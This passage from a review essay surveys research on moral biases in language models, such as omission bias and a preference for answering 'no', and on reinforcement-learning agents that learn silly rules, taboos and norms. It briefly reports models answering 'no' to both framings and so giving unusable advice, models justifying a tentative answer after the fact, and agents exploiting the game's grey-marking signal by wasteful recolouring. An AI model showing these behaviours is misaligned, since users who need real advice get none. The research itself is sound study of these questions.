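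Biases varied among the newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". GPT-5.4 mini was hardly affected by the word or its position when it answered without reasoning, even though it was close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, and wording usually has the most influence when a model is undecided. Reasoning reduced the large biases, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small ones at its maximum setting.

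GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to have a hidden preference for the affirmative verdict, scoring 0.42, the highest of all the models. But when Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the score fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, not distinguishable from zero. Even a carefully balanced test can show a bias that depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words, and had other models classify the answers. The models committed to a decision 97.5 per cent of the time. When classifiers from two companies both considered an answer a clear decision, they never disagreed about which decision it was. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of each option on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). So these models have fairly stable positions on the dilemmas, although a single yes-or-no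 question can misrepresent them.

### Reversing what happens by default

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair have the same two possible outcomes but opposite defaults. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is badly injured. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will tell them to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them.

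Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second, and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because the deer's fate then depends only on which outcome is the default. They count "yes" to both as action bias.

Across the eight models in the main test, which had to answer without explaining themselves, the average rate of omission bias was 30 per cent. Gemma 3 12B had the highest rate, at 55 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest, at 6.3 per cent. In each of the three families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one had the lower rate. Lee and colleagues also tested five further models:

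| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The first column alone doesn't show a preference for inaction, because a model that tossed a coin for every answer would say "no" to both questions a quarter of the time. Such a model would also say "yes" to both just as often, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's inconsistent answers almost all favoured inaction. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o were inconsistent slightly more often in favour of action, so they show no sign of an exaggerated human omission bias here.

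These rates also come from unusually difficult cases. The researchers prompted a model to answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only scenarios in which at least two of these philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The five models in the table averaged 7.5 per cent omission bias on a random sample from the full set of scenarios, compared with 16.6 per cent on the benchmark.

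In both versions of every scenario, "no" means doing nothing. The benchmark's questions are therefore all equivalent to the two about leaving in the roommate example, and its results can't be used to distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "no" when it answered without reasoning, so some of that model's 17.9 per cent may reflect a preference for the word rather than for inaction. Lee and colleagues didn't test people on the scenarios, so their results can't show whether the models exaggerate the human bias.

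Some prompts meant to reduce the bias worked, but others made it worse. Asking the eight original models to think step by step cut the average rate of "no" to both from 30 to 14 per cent, though only about half of that reduction went to consistent answers and the rest went to "yes" to both. Asking a model for a tentative answer and then for the best argument against it raised the rate to 40 per cent. Having the model imagine the reversed default after its tentative answer raised the rate to 57 per cent, even though that prompt described the same comparison used in the test. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered "no" uses its later reasoning to justify that answer. Prompts worked better when the model considered moral principles before giving any answer.

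### What is right and what people do

In the dilemmas so far, a model's answer could reflect what it treats as right or what it predicts people will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) asked about these separately. In each of its 1,296 prompts, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The violent crimes range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that requires hospital care, and the frauds and burglaries vary similarly in severity. Each prompt ends with one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it?

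The six models rated reporting the culprit as right more than 90 per cent of the time on average, but predicted that people would do so only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to them. For example, when a best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because theft harms people, but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. When asked what they themselves would do, the models again chose to report more than 90 per cent of the time.

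In Bicchieri's terms, the models gave different answers about empirical and normative expectations, and their stated choices followed the normative ones. They had evidently learned that people protect their friends, but they did not adopt this as a rule for themselves. A model can therefore predict a human habit without adopting it, which is reassuring if the habit is harmful. But the models may be too strict, because their averages include cases such as a shove in a hallway, which many people would not report even if a stranger did it. The researchers add that giving little weight to loyalty favours some cultures' moral views over others'.

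There is little evidence about actual people. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions matched their judgements fairly well. But the annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it. A model also has no best friend to protect, so its answer to "Do you report it?" is only a statement about an imaginary situation.

The study also compared versions of OLMo with different kinds of fine-tuning. The results suggest that fine-tuning can widen the gap between a model's answers about what people should do and its answers about what they would do, though the effect depended on model size. Together with the Llama comparison, this makes it plausible that chatbots' moral answers partly reflect an ideal of how an assistant should behave.

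### Is it a mistake to prefer inaction?

The word "bias" implies an error, and many ethicists would not accept that preferring inaction is one. They hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to throw them a rope, even if the stranger drowns in both cases. Someone could also answer "no" to both questions about the deer on principle, believing that they shouldn't order a killing but have no duty to stop somebody else's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

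The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives a reason not to cause harm by acting, rather than a reason not to act at all, so it doesn't explain why models would favour inaction even when the action breaks no moral rule. Lee and colleagues describe a model that advises a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled, but not to arrange the same surgery if it isn't. Having the surgery means being cut open in both cases, so the distinction gives little support to treating them differently.

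A default can also carry information. If surgery is scheduled, a doctor has probably recommended it, and an adviser who knows only a few sentences about the patient may be wise to go along with that. A chatbot is often in this position, so some deference to the status quo may be sensible for it even where it would be unwise for the patient's own doctor. This justification does not apply when the prompt gives all the relevant medical facts and they are the same in both cases.

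None of these arguments can justify a preference for the word "no". A model that answers "no" to leaving the call and "no" to staying on it gives no usable advice, whichever moral theory is correct. This preference is also not a pointless social norm inherited from people, because people don't follow such a rule or expect each other to.

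## Agents that learn to enforce a pointless rule

Silly rules, such as one about which hand to use for certain tasks, are common in every human society, even though enforcing them takes effort and has no direct benefit. Two projects suggest how such a rule could benefit the group that enforces it. In a simulation from 2018, silly rules helped members find out whether their group still enforced its rules. In an experiment reported between 2020 and 2022, a silly rule gave learning agents practice at punishing. Neither project used human data.

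### Learning to make Awá arrows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching Awá men. If the system used inverse reinforcement learning, it might infer that the men want arrows that fly straight, and leave out practices such as smoking the feathers. It might also make far fewer arrows, since the men shot most of their game with a shotgun.

Its arrows would fly, but the Awá might well object to them, as they did to those of the man they mocked. The ethnographers described him as the only man who didn't socialise with the rest of the village. His arrows were 2.3 metres long, while the other men's were between 1.4 and 1.7 metres, depending on the owner's height. He also used bright feathers, which the Awá associate with spirits and ancestors. Otherwise, only women use these feathers, to make headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals.

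The word "silly" therefore refers only to a rule's direct effects. This example comes from *Ontology of the self and material culture*, in which Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010) concluded that neither function nor symbolism alone can explain Awá arrow-making, because it is inseparable from the men's sense of self. If so, a man who gave up these practices might lose something important to him, and an outsider who looked only at how well the arrows fly would miss that loss.

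### How silly rules reveal enforcement

In the 2018 model, a group has a fixed set of rules that every member knows. Members meet in random pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider, called a scofflaw, then gets a chance to break a rule. Some members, called punishers, always punish violations, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small part of their payoff in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise, so nobody ever has to punish anyone.

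If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the scofflaw obeys it and loses 1 when the scofflaw breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Before each interaction, members can leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on. Apart from the cost of signaling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the partners they have met:

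estimated share of punishers = α / (α + β)

Here α and β start at values that represent the member's initial beliefs. Each punisher the member meets adds 1 to α, and each non-punisher adds 1 to β. A member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 estimates the share of punishers at 60 per cent, and meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to about 59 per cent. A member who starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 also estimates 60 per cent, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40 per cent. The second member may soon leave a group worth staying in, and will then never discover the mistake.

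Silly rules make this mistake less likely. The density of silly rules, d, is the share of interactions that they govern. At a density of 0.9, members have ten interactions for every important one, so they can observe about nine partners without any risk of being a victim of a harmful violation. The silly interactions are additional, so important ones occur as often as before. To keep the comparison fair, the model adjusts the discount factor γ, the rate at which future rewards lose value from one interaction to the next:

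γ for density d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.99 without silly rules, it rises to 0.999 when the density of silly rules is 0.9. A reward ten interactions away is then discounted about as much as a reward one interaction away would be without silly rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if signaling is free, the value of knowing the true share of punishers in advance shrinks to zero as the density approaches 1. Their proof considers a member who watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to leave. At a density of 0.9999, the member watches 100 interactions, of which only 0.01 are expected to be important, and so can learn a great deal about the group at almost no risk.

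This argument depends on punishers enforcing every rule. In a real group, the people who mock a man for his bright feathers might not defend a neighbour against a thief. Even frequent mockery would then be poor evidence of how the group responds to theft.

### When silly rules cost too much

The researchers simulated groups of 100 agents in three situations, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings.

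| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, with confidence | More groups shrink or collapse as signaling becomes more expensive |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | 60%, with little confidence | More groups survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, with little confidence | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

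In the stable groups, members already had a good estimate, so silly rules added costs without adding useful information. When signaling cost 0.02 per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly because punishers lost more by signaling than they gained from the important rule. Members are victims in half of their important interactions. With 60 per cent punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average, so each important interaction is worth 0.1 to a member. Without silly rules, a punisher loses only 0.02 to signaling for each gain of 0.1. At a silly-rule density of 0.95, a punisher has twenty interactions for every important one and loses 0.4, four times that gain. Non-punishers have no signaling costs, so punishers have the strongest reason to leave, and their departure would leave everyone else with less protection.

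When members had lost confidence for no good reason and signaling placed little burden on them, about 75 per cent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps (a timestep is the time in which a member can expect one important interaction). These groups had about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising.

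When there really were too few punishers, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules mostly collapsed within a few timesteps, while the others took considerably longer. So in this model, silly rules that take little effort help members find out sooner whether to stay, rather than holding a group together regardless of whether it works.

### A poison with a delay

Members in the 2018 model know how to punish from the start, whereas the agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) have to learn it by reinforcement. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the final version by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was published in PNAS in January 2022 and describes the same game with the same payoffs.

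Eight agents move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries, each worth 4 points. The berries come in 24 colours and grow back quickly enough that agents don't have to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison has no effect for 100 steps. After that, each berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which one caused the loss.

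This is called a credit assignment problem, and people face it too. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. The cooks generally explain the practice as tradition. An observer who knew nothing about niacin could find it as silly as smoking feathers.

A taboo can replace the delayed effect with an immediate one. An agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour, and the other agents can see this mark, but the marked agent can't. Any agent can fire a "punishing beam" at another, which takes 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points, and the mark disappears.

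| Target | Effect on punisher | Effect on target | Effect on group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | −20 + 35 = +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The group therefore loses 20 points even when a punishment is correct, because the punisher's 35-point reward only offsets the target's loss. Poison reduces the value of each berry a poisoned agent eats by 3 points, so the group recovers the 20 points if the punishment keeps an agent from being poisoned while it eats at least seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry has no such direct benefit.

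The researchers trained separate populations of 12 agents, from which they drew the eight players for each episode. They compared three conditions:

- With no rules, agents could eat any berry without receiving a mark, and punishing never paid.
- With the important rule, only the poisonous berry was taboo.
- With the silly rule, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo.

### First punishing, then obeying

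At the start of training, the agents acted at random and often punished others who had done nothing wrong. They soon learned not to do this, most quickly in the populations without rules. In the populations with taboos, agents then became better at hitting marked targets, and correct punishments increased sharply. As punishment became more reliable, agents learned to avoid the taboo berries. Punishments then fell because there were fewer violations.

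Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Their training may have made this especially difficult, because the algorithm processed experience in stretches of 100 steps, and eating a pink berry never fell in the same stretch as the start of its effect. Agents in both taboo conditions did learn to avoid it, and those with the silly rule as well as the important one spent less time poisoned. Early on, agents with both rules ate more taboo berries than those with only the important rule, since two colours were forbidden instead of one. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries in total.

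Köster and colleagues explain this by pointing out that punishing is a general skill. An agent chases and hits a marked target in the same way whichever berry the target has eaten, but it has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. The harmless taboo berry leads to more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Once agents punish quickly and reliably, others learn faster to avoid the poisonous berry.

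The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the extra taboo reduced poisoning. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) reported this second correlation as −0.5 in an intermediate version of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They suggested that it may have been weaker than the first because all the silly-rule populations punished a lot early on, which left less variation to compare.

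The researchers also tested each agent in a room that was empty except for one berry or one marked agent, for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the silly rule were more inclined to punish the marked agent and less inclined to eat the poisonous berry. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry even though nobody was there to punish them, showing that the pointless rule had become part of their policy. Both taboos had led to the same punishment during training, so the agents had no reason to treat them differently.

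### A gain in the middle of training

After the initial learning period, groups in both conditions with taboos earned more total reward than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment. Avoiding poison does not guarantee a higher total, because punishments reduce reward and an agent can avoid poison by hardly moving.

The additional gain from the silly rule was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten equal periods, and groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule in three of them. Two of these differences remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. The PNAS article lists the three periods as the fourth, fifth and sixth, or roughly 300 to 600 million steps into training. The 2020 version lists the first two as the third and fourth, and the last as the fifth in one place and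 the sixth in another. The test results are identical in both versions, so the researchers seem to have corrected the labels without changing the analysis.

They also changed how they described the gain. In the 2020 and 2021 versions, they wrote in the discussion that the group benefited only in the intermediate stages of learning, perhaps because a useless norm is a burden to maintain. In 2021 they added that this burden does much to offset the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. The discussion in the PNAS article omits both points, and in the abstract they write that the extra taboo "further improves overall returns". The three periods still appear in the results, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think that the gain was permanent.

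Two results appear only in the 2020 version. Some populations with only the important rule went back to punishing unmarked agents, which lost the group 55 points each time, but none with the silly rule did. When the researchers varied the game, the gain from the silly rule tended to be larger with more players, more types of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect. The pattern was uneven, though, and the gain was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment, so other group sizes might have produced a smaller gain.

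The experiment compared two taboos with one, so it doesn't show that a rule has to be silly to provide this benefit. A second useful taboo would presumably give agents just as much practice and also prevent harm. Köster and colleagues argued in 2021 that useful rules are harder to add because somebody has to know what causes the harm, whereas a group can invent silly rules whenever it needs them.

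The experiment also didn't include a group whose only taboo was on the harmless berry. Every correct punishment in such a group would mean a loss of 20 points, and better enforcement would not prevent any poisoning. Practice at enforcing the pointless rule was valuable in the experiment because the group also had an important rule to enforce.

### What the experimenters supplied

The game's software set both taboos, marked the agents that broke them and rewarded others for punishing them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker declared what was unlawful and private citizens enforced the law. Agents have formed their own norms in other experiments, but this one shows only how they learn to enforce rules that somebody else has chosen.

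The reward for punishing also removes the second-order free-rider problem, because punishers earn 15 points for each marked target they hit. Agents without rules received no such reward and quickly stopped punishing. Agents with taboos would probably have stopped too if punishing a marked target had always cost them 20 points. Köster and colleagues describe the reward as "hefty" and acknowledge they have not shown that punishment would evolve.

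People might punish rule-breakers because they tend to conform and because others punish those who don't punish. Köster and colleagues expect their agents would also learn to punish non-punishers if the game marked non-punishers too, but they didn't test this. They also caution that a benefit to simulated groups is not enough to establish why silly rules evolved in human societies. Their populations had only 12 agents each, and they leave it to future work to test whether larger groups learn the same way.

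### Silly rules and systems trained on human data

Neither project can show that an AI system will inherit people's pointless rules, but both suggest that a system that inherited one might not bring the group any of the rule's benefits, because those benefits depend on enforcement. In the 2018 model, members learn from seeing who is prepared to punish, and in the foraging game, agents improve by punishing each other. A chatbot that only follows a dress code it learned from text doesn't show people whether others enforce it, and it gets no practice at enforcing anything.

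Ignoring silly rules could also do harm, at least if the 2018 model applies to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether a human group would become less resilient if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars on a motorway, ignored silly rules, because its members would have fewer chances to observe enforcement. They leave the question open, and whether an AI system should follow such rules also depends on who gets to decide.

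They are more definite about two mistakes that a system could make if it learned which rules people enforce but not which ones matter. It might expect dress codes to vary as little between societies as rules against speeding, although silly rules can vary arbitrarily. And if it couldn't follow every rule, it might cut back on all of them equally, when it would do better to drop the dress code and keep to the speed limit. The foraging agents that avoided the harmless berry in an empty room had no basis for telling important rules from silly ones.

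Language models do train on human data, and *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they learn silly rules that are unlikely to appear in it. The study placed models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings where program-controlled agents followed one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag. A red X appeared on any agent that had just broken the norm. After 200 steps, each model had to use what it had concluded about the norm to complete new tasks without breaking it.

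| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |

Following a silly rule was therefore much easier for GPT-5.6 Sol than discovering one. The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but revised its inference only after it was punished itself. Many of the human participants reported learning mainly by watching others.

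Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying what it saw. They gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, then retested the model on eight norms it had already followed perfectly. It never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight. By contrast, the newcomers tested by Wynn and colleagues copied unenforced quirks along with the rule, even when this used up words they needed. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but less so when copying has a bigger downside.

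The two tests used different models, and Li and colleagues looked only at norms their model had already mastered, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The sanctions also differed. In *NormGym*, the red X appeared immediately after the forbidden move, whereas the newcomers in the other experiment received only a refusal to share reasoning, which gave no hint of what they had done wrong. As Wynn and colleagues point out, people often express disapproval through silence or avoidance, so a system that joins a human group may have to work out which of its actions caused offence.

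## How early accidents become a group's norm

In the foraging game, the experimenters chose the taboos before training began. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents developed their own. The groups started without rules, and what members happened to do and punish early in training shaped what they later enforced. The experiment used no human data, so it shows how a group of machines can create a poor norm without inheriting one.

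### A reward for punishing what others punish

The agents can fire a beam at each other. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, the game records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A shot counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent can use the whole record, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to gossip, or to a shared database of when drivers honked at each other. The record doesn't include motives, so when an agent shoots a rival to get to food first, that shot counts as disapproval too.

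Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that uses this record to predict whether the group would punish the agent it is looking at. If the classifier gives a probability p of punishment, its loss (the error that training reduces) in each recorded case is

−log p if a shot followed, or −log(1 − p) if it didn't

For example, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if a shot followed and 2.3 if it didn't.

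The classifier's predictions affect the agent's rewards. In the first of two games, which involves planting berries, an agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for firing when the classifier's probability is at least 0.5, and a penalty of 0.4 for firing when it is lower. An agent that doesn't fire gets neither. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total reward from the game and these bonuses and penalties. The new policy produces new sanctions, which enter the record and train everyone's classifier, and the cycle repeats. Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the classifier norm model. It avoids the second-order free-rider problem because the researchers built in a motive to punish.

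Meanwhile, agents learn to avoid getting shot. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps.

The cycle can turn a slight tendency into a rule, partly because of how the researchers trained the classifier. They averaged the loss separately over shots and non-shots, which gives the two equal weight however rare shots are. The classifier's probability therefore exceeds 0.5 whenever agents of a certain appearance get shot more often than average, even if they rarely get shot. If agents met grey and blue agents equally often, and fired at 3 per cent of the grey ones they could hit and 1 per cent of the blue ones, an ideal classifier would give 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for blue. Shooting a grey agent would then earn the bonus and shooting a blue one would incur the penalty, so the difference of two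 percentage points would tend to grow.

### Planting berries together

The berry game has 16 agents and 384 patches, each of which grows red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a patch in a different colour. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry, and the other half get 2 for a green berry. Agents get 1 point for a berry of any other colour, so none of them gets extra points for blue.

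Berries ripen faster when more patches share their colour. At each step, the chance that an empty patch produces a berry is 0.0000025 times the number of patches of that colour. With 128 patches of each colour, the field produces at most about 0.12 berries a step. If all 384 patches have the same colour, it produces up to 0.37, three times as many. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a collection of test games including a version of this one, points out that a group that settles on one crop early can harvest faster for the rest of the episode.

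Two problems make it hard for agents to establish a shared crop. The start-up problem is that a single agent can do little on its own, and others may be replanting the same patches in another colour. The free-rider problem arises because planting takes time an agent could spend eating, and once most agents plant the same colour, an agent that only eats still benefits from the faster growth. Choosing a colour is therefore a coordination problem, while the work of planting creates a social dilemma.

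The game gives each agent the colour it last planted and sometimes turns it grey after it eats. These signs help agents identify free-riders, because the classifier sees only a single image. In an earlier version of the game, when nearly all the patches had the same colour, agents had little left to replant, so even hard-working ones turned grey and looked like free-riders. They developed a wasteful habit of rapidly recolouring berries just to avoid turning grey. The researchers stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as the crop became more uniform.

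### What the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups on the berry game. In the groups with classifiers, the most common colour came to occupy more than half of the patches on average, a larger share than in groups of ordinary reinforcement learners. The groups with classifiers also scored more points in total, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment and ignoring the built-in bonuses. They fired about as often as the ordinary groups, so the gain probably came from their choice of targets. Agents became more likely to be punished for replanting berries in a less common colour or for not planting at all.

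Ten more groups learned a second game, in which agents eat apples and clean up two types of pollution. Apples grow faster when the group cleans up mostly one type, and cleaning both equally is no better than not cleaning at all. Groups with classifiers concentrated on one type and earned significantly more than ordinary groups, although they also fired more often. The apples are worth the same whichever type the agents clean, so the choice is arbitrary and neither option is inefficient.

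In the berry game, some groups settled on a worse choice, blue, which no agent prefers to red or green. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to treat blue planters as acceptable. This gives agents a reason to plant more blue, which reinforces the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues say such outcomes are clearly visible in their plots, but they don't count how often these outcomes occur.

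The payoffs in the table show what these groups lose if every agent eats an equal share of the harvest. A share from a single-colour field counts as one berry. In the mixed field, agents eat whatever they come across.

| Field | Berries per agent | Points for agents that prefer red | Points for agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 1 | 2 |
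| Equal mix | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing from blue to red would double the points of half the agents and leave the other half's unchanged, so blue is an inefficient norm. It is still more than twice as good as an equal mix, so on these figures it isn't harmful. The figures leave out the time spent on planting and the losses from punishment, which a group without a shared crop might partly avoid.

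### The way from blue to red

A blue group would first lose berries if it tried to change. If a fraction x of the patches is red and the rest are blue, the harvest relative to a single-colour field is

x² + (1 − x)²

Halfway through the change, the field produces only half as many berries as before. The average agent's score falls from 1 point to 0.63 and doesn't return to 1 until 80 per cent of the patches are red. Agents that prefer red are better off than before once two-thirds of the patches have changed. Those that prefer green are worse off until the last blue patch has gone, when their score returns to 1.

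The change is therefore harder than the switch from B to A in the earlier game, where everyone eventually gains. Here, half of the agents have nothing to gain from red, and the other half nothing to gain from green. Anyone who starts planting red among blue planters is also likely to be punished.

### Fixing what counts as an offence

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers partway. They give two figures for when this happened in the berry game, 50 million and 100 million steps, out of roughly 450 to 500 million. After that, each agent's model of what the group punishes stayed fixed while training continued to change its policy.

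To find out whether this was necessary, they let the classifiers keep learning in 10 groups that played the cleaning game. Rewards rose sharply at first and then quickly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but could not confirm either:

- Agents may go on firing at random while they explore. If cooperative agents are the main targets left, the classifier may learn to recommend punishing them.
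- Once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier no longer sees examples of it. It may forget that the group used to punish it, so the behaviour can return.

They tested two other changes, again with 10 groups each. When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, the groups earned more than ordinary learners but less than groups with a public record, perhaps because each classifier had far fewer examples. They also reduced the bonus for punishing with the group from 1 to 0.9, and the penalty for punishing against it from 2 to 0.9, so an agent could gain by shooting an acceptable neighbour if this got it one more apple, worth 1. Rewards fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners. All these tests used the cleaning game, so they don't show how the same changes would affect a group's chances of settling on blue.

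A fixed classifier keeps a group from forgetting a norm, whether the norm is useful or harmful. If blue berries became poisonous late in training, a blue group's classifiers would still treat blue planters as acceptable, and agents would still earn a bonus for shooting anyone classified as unacceptable. The group might still change, because its policies would keep learning from the berries. Some mostly blue fields shifted slightly late in training, which Vinitsky and colleagues think may be because no agent prefers blue. But they never changed the payoffs after a norm had formed, so their results don't show whether a group could abandon a norm that had become harmful. Letting the classifiers keep learning is not an obvious solution, because in the cleaning game it undid most of the early gain.

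Vinitsky and colleagues hope people could one day use the same system of sanctions, for example by honking at self-driving cars, so that the cars adapt to local customs. A classifier trained on honks would also learn from drivers who honk at someone for keeping to the speed limit. If its developers stopped updating it, the cars could go on enforcing that custom after the drivers had changed their minds.

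### Replacing every member

*Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a norm that arose from early accidents ends when a group brings in new members, who had no part in its history. The norm it studies is a convention that no one enforces by punishment.

Their agents gather wood and stone and can sell them to a separate agent, the market decider. A sale succeeds only if the decider correctly guesses which resource the agent is offering. The decider sees each agent's unique code, so it can learn what each one is good at. When the codes had no connection with skill, its guesses matched the agents' skills 95 per cent of the time.

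In the next study, part of each code showed which group an agent belonged to. In one group, for instance, twice as many agents were good at chopping wood as at mining stone. The decider learned this pattern before it learned about individuals, and began to expect wood from everyone in the group. Skilled miners then did better by offering wood, which made the decider's expectation more accurate. The effect was weak in a population of 30, but in a population of 600 the decider relied almost entirely on the stereotype when judging agents with the less common skill.

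Gelpí and colleagues then replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their group. After five rounds, none of the original agents remained and the stereotype had no basis in skill, yet the agents' behaviour had become more stereotyped. The researchers then replaced the decider with an untrained one, which learned the same stereotype from the agents. By the end, the agents' collective reward was significantly lower than before the replacements began.

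The convention survived partly because the agents and the decider were replaced at different times. New agents met a decider that already held the stereotype, and the new decider met agents that already acted on it. Replacing everyone at once would presumably have ended the convention, but established groups can rarely do that.

The convention reduced total reward, but it may not be inefficient in the strict sense, because ending it could make some agents worse off. Before the replacements, agents with their group's more common skill earned more than similar agents in the population without group labels, while those with the less common skill earned less.

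People adapted in a similar way in a version of the task with 447 participants. When the decider expected them to bring a resource they were bad at gathering, they brought it more and more often. Their support for social hierarchy had no meaningful effect on how much they relied on stereotypes. Everyone played with recordings of the artificial agents, so participants couldn't change the convention. The study therefore shows that people will adapt to a poor convention, but not whether a group of people would change one.

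### Norms that fade

Groups can also lose norms without deciding to. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that follow norms without sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of rules and tries to work out which of 68 possible rules they follow. After each action it observes, it updates its belief in each rule:

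new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the action if the rule is in force

The researchers gave the agents a motive to obey any rule they believed in, which let accidents become rules. A newcomer that watched three experienced agents follow five rules had learned 83 per cent of the real rules after 300 steps, but only 32 per cent of the rules it had adopted were real. For instance, newcomers inferred that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody could break the supposed rule. Some of the other mistaken rules nearly duplicated real ones.

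In another test, three agents began with no established rules. They tried out possible rules, saw each other doing so and eventually agreed on some, many of them silly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the silly rules probably arose because the agents followed rules for the sake of following them. They expect more useful norms from agents that choose strategically which rules to follow.

They also simulated generations in which agents died and inexperienced ones took their place. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The groups forgot all their obligations, such as the rule that cleaners must clean the river, even when agents lived for 600 steps. The cleaning rule was useful because a clean river let more apples grow, whereas prohibitions on picking apples from sparse areas had little effect on welfare. A newcomer could learn a prohibition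 from all five of the other agents, but could learn a role's obligations from only one. Agents also reconsidered every 10 steps which rules to follow, so they often abandoned long tasks. Whether a rule survived therefore depended on how easily newcomers could observe it and how reliably agents could carry it out, so less useful rules could outlast more useful ones.

### Changing a norm on purpose

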